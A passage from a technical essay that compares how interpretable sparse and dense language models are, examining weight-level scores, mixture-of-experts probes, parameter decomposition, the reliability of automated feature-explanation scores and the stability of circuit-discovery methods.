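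Matching the losses matters, because otherwise the sparse model might have simpler circuits just because it was a worse model. But some of the difference comes from what they count. If a circuit contains 10 channels that feed 10 neurons, a dense model has 100 connections between them, whereas a sparse one might have 15. The sparse circuit would then be smaller even if both models used exactly the same number of parts. (Drori also questions how faithfully circuits pruned from sparse models reflect what those models do.)

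Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and irregularly scattered zeros usually prevent a program from using these circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable is an unsolved problem.

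### Why a sparse weight should have a steadier role

An incoming weight affects the prediction only at positions where its channel is active and its neuron responds to the change. If the channel carries one feature and the neuron has one use, a short predicate can describe what those positions have in common. Superposition makes this less likely in a dense model.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately created superposition. They trained a small story model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, where only the 8 most active neurons pass anything on at any position. Then they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each original neuron corresponded mostly to about 20 neurons in the dense copy, and each neuron in the copy drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons. One neuron in the copy combined body parts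 after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

The weights were mixed in the same way. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of those of the neurons it had absorbed, with a cosine similarity of around 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.) If ordinary dense models are built like this, a single weight blends many roles, and no short description could cover most of them. The experiment can't show that ordinary models are built this way, because its dense layer was copying a layer that already had separate roles.

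When a weight has several roles, its score also depends more on how often each one comes up in the text. Suppose a weight lowers the loss on one slice of text by 8 units at import statements and by 2 at closing brackets. A predicate for import statements scores 8/10, or 0.80, and the weight passes. If the next slice has half as many import statements and the same number of closing brackets, the score is 4/6, or 0.67, and the weight fails. A weight that acts only at import statements would score 1 on both slices (8/8 and 4/4).

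Sparse models might have steadier scores simply because they have fewer weights, so each weight tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure. The sparse story model has about 0.5 million nonzero weights and the dense model has 1.4 million, so if both learned equally well, the average gain per weight would be 2.8 times as large in the sparse model. Its weights could then pass more often on repeated scoring even if their roles were no clearer.

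Gao and colleagues found that even in sparsely trained models, concepts are often spread over several parts that also do other things, though to a much lesser extent than in dense models. Their circuit for counting nested brackets needs only a handful of connections, but the six channels it runs through have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

### Does the gap widen?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that the gap widens depends on how we measure it. We can subtract the dense model's pass rate from the sparse model's, or divide one by the other:

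| Comparison | In-sample | One held-out slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse and dense story models, difference in percentage points | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Sparse and dense story models, ratio | 1.6 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Sparse Python model and Pythia-70m, difference in percentage points | 25.3 | 30.3 | 14.6 |
| Sparse Python model and Pythia-70m, ratio | 3.1 | 7.1 | about 38 |

For the story models, the better matched pair, the difference in percentage points stays the same and the ratio rises. For the Python model and Pythia, the difference rises on the first held-out slice and then falls to about half, while the ratio rises throughout. The claim therefore holds for the ratio in both pairs, but for the difference only on that slice.

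The difference in pass rates gives how many more interpretable weights we would expect among 100 nonzero weights of the sparse model than among 100 of the dense one. For the story models, it is about eight, whichever test we use. The ratio is how many times as likely a nonzero weight is to pass in the sparse model as in the dense one. The ratio matters more to someone deciding how much to trust a pass, because it rises when the dense model loses a larger share of its passes than the sparse model does.

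However, the ratio can rise even if nothing unusual happens in the dense model. Both story models lost 4.2 percentage points on the first held-out slice. Subtracting the same amount from two unequal numbers always increases their ratio, so equal numbers of lucky passes in the two models would have produced this result. The ratio also depends on whether we count passes or failures, and it hardly changes if we count failures. Weights in the dense story model are 1.10 times as likely to fail as those in the sparse one in-sample, 1.10 times on one held-out slice and 1.09 times on the robust test.

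The larger ratios are very uncertain because the dense models have so few robust weights. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 3 to 14 for the story models' ratio of 6.4. The ratio of 38 could be as low as about 8 or well over 100, since it is based on only about two robust weights in Pythia. The differences on the robust test are more precise, with standard errors of about 1.3 for the 8.1-point difference and 1.7 for the 14.6-point difference. Whether measured as a ratio or a difference, the sparse models' lead is too large to be sampling error.

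### What else differs between the models

The comparison between the Python model and Pythia says little about sparsity by itself, because almost everything else about the two models differs too:

- **Training text.** The Python model learned from generated code, part of which Gao and colleagues designed to be especially simple and repetitive, hoping that this would make circuits easier to find. Pythia's text, from The Pile, is much more varied.
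- **Code and prose.** Python has fixed keywords and strict punctuation, which suits predicates that check for particular tokens.
- **Tokenizer.** The Python model has only 2,048 tokens, and Pythia has many times more. Besides splitting names into fragments, a small vocabulary leaves fewer variants of the same word for a predicate to list.
- **Size and design.** The models differ in depth, width and number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also limit how many activations can be nonzero, and they add a separate table that predicts the next token directly from the current one, so that the other layers don't need to memorise common pairs.

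The limit on activations could matter a great deal, because a weight that has no effect at most positions is easier to describe. Some of the Python model's high pass rate may come from the limit rather than its zero weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had to score the sparse model on CodeParrot instead of its own training text, which probably lowered its pass rates.

The story models share a training corpus, so most of these objections don't apply to them, but they differ in width and perhaps in ability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a loss of 2.98 nats on the story corpus for the sparse model and give no figure for the dense one. If the sparse model predicts less well, it may depend more on simple patterns, such as which word usually follows another. Short predicates describe such patterns easily, so the sparse model's weights might look interpretable because it has learned less.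 A dense model with the same loss would be a better control.

### Comparing weights with similar effects

Sparse models also have many more weights with large ablation effects, and such weights pass more often. To control for this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim group the weights by the size of their ablation effect and compare the models within each group. They report the same ranking of models in every group.

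Suppose, as an invented example, that in both story models 25% of the weights with effects of at least 0.0001 nats are robustly interpretable, and 1.5% of the weaker ones are. If the dense model had no weights in the stronger group, its overall rate would be 1.5%. If about 34% of the sparse model's weights were in that group, its rate would be 9.6%, as reported. The whole gap would then come from the sizes of the effects, even though weights of the same strength were equally interpretable in both models.

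The comparison within groups counts against this explanation, but the evidence is limited. The sample from Pythia contains no weights in the strongest group, so Pythia can't be ranked there. The dense story model has only about six robust weights, spread over several groups, and moving one or two of them could change the order. Each group also appears to cover about a factor of ten, so the sparse model's weights could be stronger than the dense model's within the same group.

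The result therefore makes it less likely that effect size explains the whole gap, but doesn't show how much of the gap effect size does explain. Matching individual weights by effect size and measurement error would give a better estimate. So would testing many more of the dense models' strongest weights, instead of sampling at random, which picks almost none of them.

Whether we should control for effect size depends on the question. Sparse training concentrates the computation in fewer, stronger weights, so if we want to know whether it produces more weights that a person can explain, we should leave the stronger effects in the comparison. We need to hold effect size constant only if we want to know whether a sparse weight has a clearer role than an equally strong dense one.

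### Interpretable weights as a share of what?

All the published rates leave out the zeros, which makes it easy to misjudge how many interpretable weights a model has. Suppose both story models had a million places for a weight, as they would if they had the same architecture at a smaller scale:

| | Sparse story model | Dense story model |
|---|---|---|
| Places for a weight | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
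| Nonzero weights | 20,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Robust rate | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Robust weights | 1,920 | about 15,000 |

The dense model would have nearly eight times as many interpretable weights, despite its much lower rate. A sparse model can therefore have a high rate because training removed most of the uninterpretable weights, rather than because it created more interpretable ones.

The actual models differ in size, which changes the result. With Drori's figures of 0.5 million and 1.4 million nonzero weights, the same rates would give about 48,000 robust weights in the sparse model and 21,000 in the dense one. These counts are only illustrative, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the rates on MLP weights, while the totals include other weights too. All of the dense model's robust weights could also be due to chance.

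Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zeros as trivially interpretable and conclude that the great majority of parameters in their sparse models have explanations. In the sparse story model, 98% of parameters are zero and 9.6% of the remaining 2% have explanations, for a total of about 98.2%. Nearly all of that total comes from the sparsity that training imposed, and a network with nothing but zeros would get 100%. The zeros do help a reader, though, because the digit neuron has only nine inputs to read and the missing connections show which channels it ignores.

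Neither percentage shows how much of a model's behaviour the explanations cover. To measure that, we would need the interpretable weights' share of the total effect on the loss, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report. In the sparse models, this share could be well above the robust rate, because interpretability is most common among the weights with the largest effects.

### Few active neurons instead of few weights

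Korznikov and colleagues' model provides the control that the story models lack. They trained 35 small models on the same stories in the same order, using seven layer widths and five settings for the maximum number of active neurons, including no limit. Two of the dense models are especially useful for comparison because one reaches the same loss as the main sparse model and the other has the same width.

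For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that activated the neuron most. Using only this description, it then sorted 20 other passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
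| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse model, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons are easier to describe than those of the dense model with the same loss, so its lead isn't merely a result of predicting worse. The extra width doesn't explain the lead either. Korznikov and colleagues report that the sparse model's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with the same loss. Guessing would score 0.5, and the sparse model's margin above that is about 3.5 times as large as the dense model's (0.366 against 0.105).

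Limiting the number of active neurons also worsens a model's performance, though apparently much less than removing weights does. To match the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, the sparse model needed 8,192. Tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same, according to the formula Korznikov and colleagues fitted to all 35 models. They tested this only on five-layer models trained on simple children's stories, with a single random seed.

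This is strong evidence that sparse activity makes neurons easier to describe, even in a model whose weights are almost all nonzero. It doesn't show that individual weights are easier to describe, because each neuron reads from all 256 channels, and a channel can carry many features even if the neuron has one clear meaning. Scoring this model's weights with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's procedure would help separate the effect of few active neurons from that of few nonzero weights. The scores also come from a single test on held-out passages, with no in-sample scores for comparison, so we can't tell whether the gap widens on fresh text.

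In *Self-Ablating Transformers More Interpretability, Less Sparsity*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch off all but a few neurons and attention units at a time, then ran them as ordinary dense transformers. One of these models had an average explanation score of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for a normal model. The score is a correlation between simulated and real activations on new inputs. On a standard grammatical task, all eight of their models needed fewer connections than the normal model's 79. The model that scored 0.46 was one of two that needed only 30, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 16% higher than the normal model's.

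The gain of 0.05 is small, and the weaker predictions again raise the possibility that the models are easier to explain because they learned less. Ferrao and colleagues also conclude from a rise in the L1 norm that their models became less sparse overall. But this norm adds up the sizes of numbers instead of counting zeros, so it can rise simply because the numbers get larger. They also describe it as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another. The result is weak evidence that interpretability can improve without sparsity.

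### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the only sparse design here that is already common in large language models. They divide an MLP layer into separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared such models with dense ones, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and ordinary text. For each concept, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise it from a few neurons, then tested the probe on the quarter of the tokens held out from training.

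Single-neuron probes on experts often did almost as well as probes with many neurons, while single-neuron probes on dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Total parameter count alone doesn't explain it, since a model with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion did better than a related dense model with 7 billion.

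However, the comparison gives the experts more chances to score well. Herbst and colleagues report the best layer for each concept, and in a mixture-of-experts model they also choose the best expert. A dense model with 16 layers therefore has 16 candidates, while a model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers has 1,024. If all candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be expected to exceed the true value by about 1.8 standard deviations with 16 candidates and 3.2 with 1,024.

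Each expert's probe also has fewer test tokens, because Herbst and colleagues use only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If this is one token in 16, the standard deviation is about four times as large. Together, the two effects could make selection inflation about seven times as large as in the dense model, if the same test tokens are used to pick the winner and to report its score. Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the inflation, but the inflation grows with sparser routing, where the reported advantage is largest.

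The router can also make the task easier. Herbst and colleagues start with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but the tokens that reach one expert may be mostly of one kind. They score probes by F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 when half the tokens show the concept and 0.95 when 90% do. Unless the researchers rebalance the tokens after routing, an expert's neuron could appear to detect a concept that the router had already separated out.

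Selection of this kind may not explain the whole advantage, but it should be tested separately, for example by choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another. Researchers also disagree about what whole experts do. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, while *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites work in which one expert serves several subject areas and other work that casts doubt on whether experts specialise by subject at all.

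### Reading dense models in other units

A dense model can be readable even if its weights have a low pass rate, because the weights may be the wrong parts to explain. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for describing computation as the features extracted by separately trained networks. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In a task where the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as finding the state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

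This evidence challenges the idea that dense models have no compact circuits, but it concerns particular tasks. A neuron that helps with subject–verb agreement may do unrelated things elsewhere. The evidence is compatible with the low scores for single weights, because those scores test whether one description of a weight holds over a whole corpus.

Parameter decomposition still studies the weights but divides them up differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a method called VPD to a dense four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile. The model is similar in size and training text to Pythia-70m, in which almost no raw weights are robustly interpretable.

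VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent detects one pattern across the matrix's inputs and adds one pattern to its outputs. If subcomponent c has input pattern v and output pattern u, then:

weight from input i to output j = Σ_c (vᵢ × uⱼ for subcomponent c) + a small remainder

The method trains the subcomponents so that as few as possible are needed at each position. It also trains them so that removing any combination of the rest, wholly or partly, doesn't change the model's output much. Training tries some combinations at random and uses an optimiser to search for others that change the output as much as possible.

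The decomposition of 24 matrices used 9,972 subcomponents, or about 415 per matrix. On average, 205 mattered at any one position, fewer than nine per matrix. Each raw weight in this model is the sum of hundreds of contributions, and different ones matter in different contexts. If the decomposition is right, this explains why a single weight in a dense model rarely has a short description. The decomposition also leaves about 10,000 subcomponents to explain, instead of the roughly 28 million weights outside the model's embeddings.

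Braun and colleagues tested the decomposition as a whole on validation text. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats. With all the subcomponents but without the remainder, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 when they randomly weakened the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when they kept only the subcomponents above various thresholds of importance. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training, and 3.02 after 8%.

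The decomposition also fails when someone searches for combinations of supposedly irrelevant subcomponents that badly disrupt the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25 nats after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable.

To test whether the subcomponents have clear meanings, Braun and colleagues showed a language model several passages in which a subcomponent matters and one in which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they filtered out weak cases, the subcomponents did about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way. This test shows that the passages have something in common, but it doesn't require anyone to state what that is, so it can't show whether a written description would still fit new text. To compare the subcomponents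 fairly with the scores for raw weights, researchers would need to write predicates for them on one slice of text and score those predicates on others.

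## The same test on neurons, features and circuit edges

Before language models could write explanations, researchers knew that an explanation can fit a body of text without describing the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were questions about what a song meant, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each corpus suggested a clear explanation unrelated to the other two.

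Two people examined lists of the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

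Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which corpus a sentence came from, so each corpus occupies a separate region. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Held-out sentences from the same corpus can't reveal this problem because they would show the same pattern, so the researchers advise testing on several datasets.

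Their "neurons" were entries in the list of numbers BERT uses to summarise a sentence, so the result may not apply equally to units of an MLP layer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons promoting one particular next token may not have this problem, because they should promote it in any context.

### Scoring the features of sparse autoencoders

Much of the later work on automated scoring concerns features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few of them at a time.

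A direct test of whether feature scores repeat comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used autoencoders for two models: Pythia-160M, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each feature, a language model reads up to ten passages of 32 tokens that activate it and writes an explanation. A second language model then judges the explanation in four ways:

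| Metric | What the judge does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature activates | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Sorts passages into activating and non-activating | Accuracy of the sorting (0.5 for guessing) |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | Accuracy of the decisions (0.5 for guessing) |
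| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | How consistently the passages with the concept have the highest activations |

The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time, using four corpora, two explainers, four wordings of each explanation and five draws of examples. For each draw, they picked ten of the 100 passages that activate the feature most and wrote a new explanation from them.

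To measure repeatability, they used the intraclass correlation, the same ratio as the reliability of weight scores. For Pythia-160M, they found:

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |

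With new examples from the same corpus, reliability is well below 0.5 for every metric, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor. The values for Apertus are lower still, from −0.078 for purity to 0.162 for fuzzing. Low reliability across corpora is less damaging, because a feature may really have a narrower role in code than in encyclopedia articles, whereas the choice of examples within a corpus is arbitrary.

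### What a negative value means

The estimated share of the variance can fall below zero, which is impossible for the true share. The formula subtracts the mean square within features from the mean square between them, so the estimate is negative when the features' averages differ by less than expected by chance. With five draws, the lowest possible value is −0.25.

The 95% interval around −0.021 includes zero (−0.073 to 0.036), so the study found no sign that simulation scores reflect lasting differences between Pythia's features. The researchers make a stronger claim, that the rankings are less consistent than chance. The result doesn't show that the features are meaningless, since the value would also be near zero if they all deserved the same score.

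On Apertus, the intervals for simulation and purity lie wholly below zero, which suggests that something other than luck is at work. The average scores for each draw offer a clue:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
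| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

Van der Ben and colleagues stress that stable averages hide unstable individual scores. This is true of detection and fuzzing but clearly false of simulation and purity. Detection's average on Pythia, for example, stays between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws.

The average simulation score over about 240 features varies by more than 0.6 between draws, and it rises and falls almost identically in two models that have no features in common. If the program had drawn examples independently for each feature, the average should vary by only about 0.02. Something about each draw must have been the same for every feature. The program may, for example, have reused a random seed and so picked the same ten ranks out of 100 for every feature in a draw.

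The version of the intraclass correlation used for draws counts shifts like these as error, which can push it below zero. A rough correction for the shifts, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives a reliability on Pythia of about 0.12 for both simulation and purity. That is still very poor, so the correction doesn't change the main finding.

### The top ten change almost completely

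People often use feature scores to choose a few features for closer study or for steering a model. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore also measured how far the k highest-scoring features stay the same. If A and B are the top-k lists from two draws and N is the number of features:

overlap = (features in both A and B) / (features in A or B or both)

overlap expected by chance ≈ k / (2N − k)

lift = overlap / overlap expected by chance

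The first quantity, the overlap between two lists, is their Jaccard index. Lift is this overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no more than random lists would. With 239 features and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 10/468, or 0.021. Two lists that share one feature have an overlap of 1/19 and a lift of about 2.5.

With redrawn examples on Pythia, the average lift at k = 10 was 0.82 for simulation, 1.68 for purity, 2.09 for detection and 6.19 for fuzzing. A lift of 0.82 means one shared feature for every three pairs of lists. When only the wording of the explanation changed, the lift for detection was 42.87, or nine shared features out of ten.

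Detection scores have a further problem with ties. The judge gives yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so scores move in steps of 0.05. In the published examples, every detection score is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. Many features must have the same score, so which ten rank highest depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

### Procedure against design

Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, so van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. In their table, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation for simulation on Pythia (59% in their text), the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the design for 2%. For every metric on both models, the four procedural choices together account for more of the variation than the design does.

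The comparison is somewhat biased against design, because it compares one source of variation with the sum of four. It also seems to mix differences in average scores with changes in individual features' scores. On Pythia, average detection scores differ by up to 0.033 between corpora and 0.021 between designs, yet the corpus accounts for 60% of the variation and the design for 1%. Most of the corpus's share probably comes from individual features whose scores change from one corpus to another. Nobody can measure such changes between designs, because a feature in one autoencoder has no exact counterpart in another.

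For simulation, a researcher who scored two designs on different draws could still easily rank them in the wrong order. On Pythia, the largest difference between two designs' average scores was 0.154, far less than the 0.646 between the highest and lowest draws.

### Why weight scores repeat so much better

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliabilities of 85–90% for weights in sparse models. These are much higher than 0.178 or −0.021, but the two studies repeat different things.

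Each new draw changes only the text for a weight, whose predicate stays fixed, but changes both the explanation and the examples for a feature. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because explanations from different draws were very similar, and rewording an explanation hardly changed the simulation scores as long as the passages stayed the same. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729.

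The amount of text is a more likely cause. The program tests a predicate at every position in a slice of the corpus, whereas the detection metric uses about 20 short passages. If the error variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of passages, raising reliability from 17.8% to between 85% and 90% would take roughly 500 to 800 passages per feature, or about 26 to 42 times as many. About 80 would match the 47% for weights in Pythia-70m.

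The scores also come from different kinds of measurement. A weight's score depends on the measured loss, so the same text gives the same score apart from numerical error. A feature's score depends on a language model's judgement. That judgement can't be the main source of noise in simulation scores, because they barely changed when the judge read the same passages with a reworded explanation. It may be the main source in fuzzing scores, since rewording alone lowered their reliability to 0.24. Causal measurement can also give unsteady scores, as it does for weights with tiny ablation effects.

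Finally, features may differ less from one another than weights do. In a single draw, the detection scores of Pythia's features have a standard deviation of about 0.055, which is little more than one step of the scale. In sparse models, some weights score close to 1 and others score far lower. The same amount of error would therefore make the feature scores look much less reliable than the weight scores.

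It would be easy to test two of these hypotheses separately by writing one explanation per feature, keeping it fixed, and scoring it on many fresh sets of passages, varying the size of the set. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their scoring passages as held out, but according to their appendix, both the explainer and the detection test normally use the ten passages with the highest activations. If these are the same ten, the scores are in-sample.

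### Testing beyond the strongest examples

Pythia's average simulation score was about 0.7 with the ten strongest examples, but about 0.2 over the five draws from the top 100. The two experiments may have used different features, but the size of the drop suggests that the explanations fit the strongest activations much better than the others in the top 100.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness in studies of image models. In most such studies, paid raters see the images that activate a neuron most and say whether an explanation fits them. The explanation "dogs" would pass if those images all showed dogs, even if most other pictures of dogs didn't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across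 all images.

Having three raters label every image would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no examples at all. The solution is importance sampling, which picks each image with a probability roughly proportional to:

| (activation − average activation) × (guessed concept value − average guess) |

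The guesses come from an image-recognition model that takes little compute to run. The calculation gives less weight to images that were more likely to be picked, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

Raters in this study also made mistakes about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a single "yes" is correct only about 6% of the time, because mistaken "yes" answers on the other 99% far outnumber correct ones. Three independent "yes" answers raise the probability to about 75%. Combining ratings by Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two methods cut the cost of a large comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

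The same idea could make weight scores more precise. The program could use the KL divergence it already records to take most of its samples from inputs where a weight affects the output, then correct for the uneven sampling. So far, the efficiency gains have been measured only in image models.

### Circuit edges

Researchers who study circuits score the connections, or edges, between a model's components. To score an edge, they might run the model on "The book on the table" but give that edge the activation it would have for "The books on the table", then measure how much the model's preference for a singular verb changes. They average this change over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest scores as the circuit.

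Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these scores vary. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Scores that vary widely between prompts can still have a precise average, however. Over 1,000 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives the average a relative standard error of 1.6%, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 3.2%. Much of the instability probably arises at the cut-off, where edges with nearly equal scores move in and out of the circuit.

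The circuits themselves changed considerably when Méloux and colleagues resampled each set of prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Changing the method could alter the circuit much more. For one task in a version of Llama 3.2, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086.

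Some of this instability comes from the approximation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves a method that moves the input gradually from one prompt to the other and records at each step how sensitive the output is to an edge. The older method multiplies the average of these sensitivities by the edge's total change. The new one multiplies each sensitivity by the edge's change in that step.

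Suppose an edge's activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps and then stays constant, while the output's sensitivity to it is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The output changes by 2. The new method gives the edge a score of 2, but the older method gives it a score of 1. The circuits that the new method found on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as the older method's did, and often more.

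A better estimator doesn't help when the phrasing of the prompts changes. Wu and colleagues found that a model uses different circuits for the same task when the prompts are built on different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Méloux and colleagues had reported an overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

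Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training makes a model rely on one circuit for all templates, and found no strong evidence that it does.

### A stability check and its limits

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check for anyone who reports feature scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, varying one factor, by default the draw of examples. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top-k lift is at least 2. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

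None of their four metrics passes both parts of the test on redrawn examples in either model. Fuzzing comes closest, with a lift above 2 in both models. Weights in the sparse models would easily pass the first part, while those in Pythia-70m would narrowly fail it at 47%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report how much the top-scoring weights agree between slices, though their ten held-out scores per weight are enough to calculate it.

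A lift of 2 is easier to reach than a correlation of 0.5. With 239 features and lists of ten, two lists with a lift of 2 share fewer than one feature on average, so a nearly useless ranking can pass. Even precise scores can fail the correlation threshold if all the features are equally well explained.

Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing the test as a minimum condition for comparing studies and say it does not guarantee that the scores measure interpretability. Their evidence comes from one judge, one layer in each model and at most 267 features per condition.

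For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The difficulty of meeting this threshold depends on the circuit's size. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 5/7, or about 0.71. For the average to reach 0.8, at least three in ten pairs would therefore have to be identical.

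## Artefacts that fresh data does not remove

A stability check shows whether a score repeats on fresh data, but it can't detect a mistake that the scoring procedure makes on every sample of text. Using more text makes the score more precise without correcting the mistake. To find such mistakes, researchers run the procedure on something that should score badly, such as an explanation paired with the wrong feature, or an untrained network. If the procedure still gives a high score, the score doesn't measure what it appears to.

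### Passing the test without reading the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. In fuzzing, a language model decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an explanation.

A typical run has 20 passages in which the feature is active and 5 in which it isn't. The program cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them the peak is at the central, ninth token. It marks every token with at least 0.3 times the peak activation, which nearly always includes the centre. Inactive passages have no activation to mark, so the program marks random positions instead. But it resets the random number generator to the same seed for each passage, so the marks always fall in the same places and almost never at the centre.

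A rule that accepts a passage whenever its ninth token is marked can therefore do well without using the explanation, or even the text. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule reached 0.979, while the language models that produced the stored scores reached 0.838. A second rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

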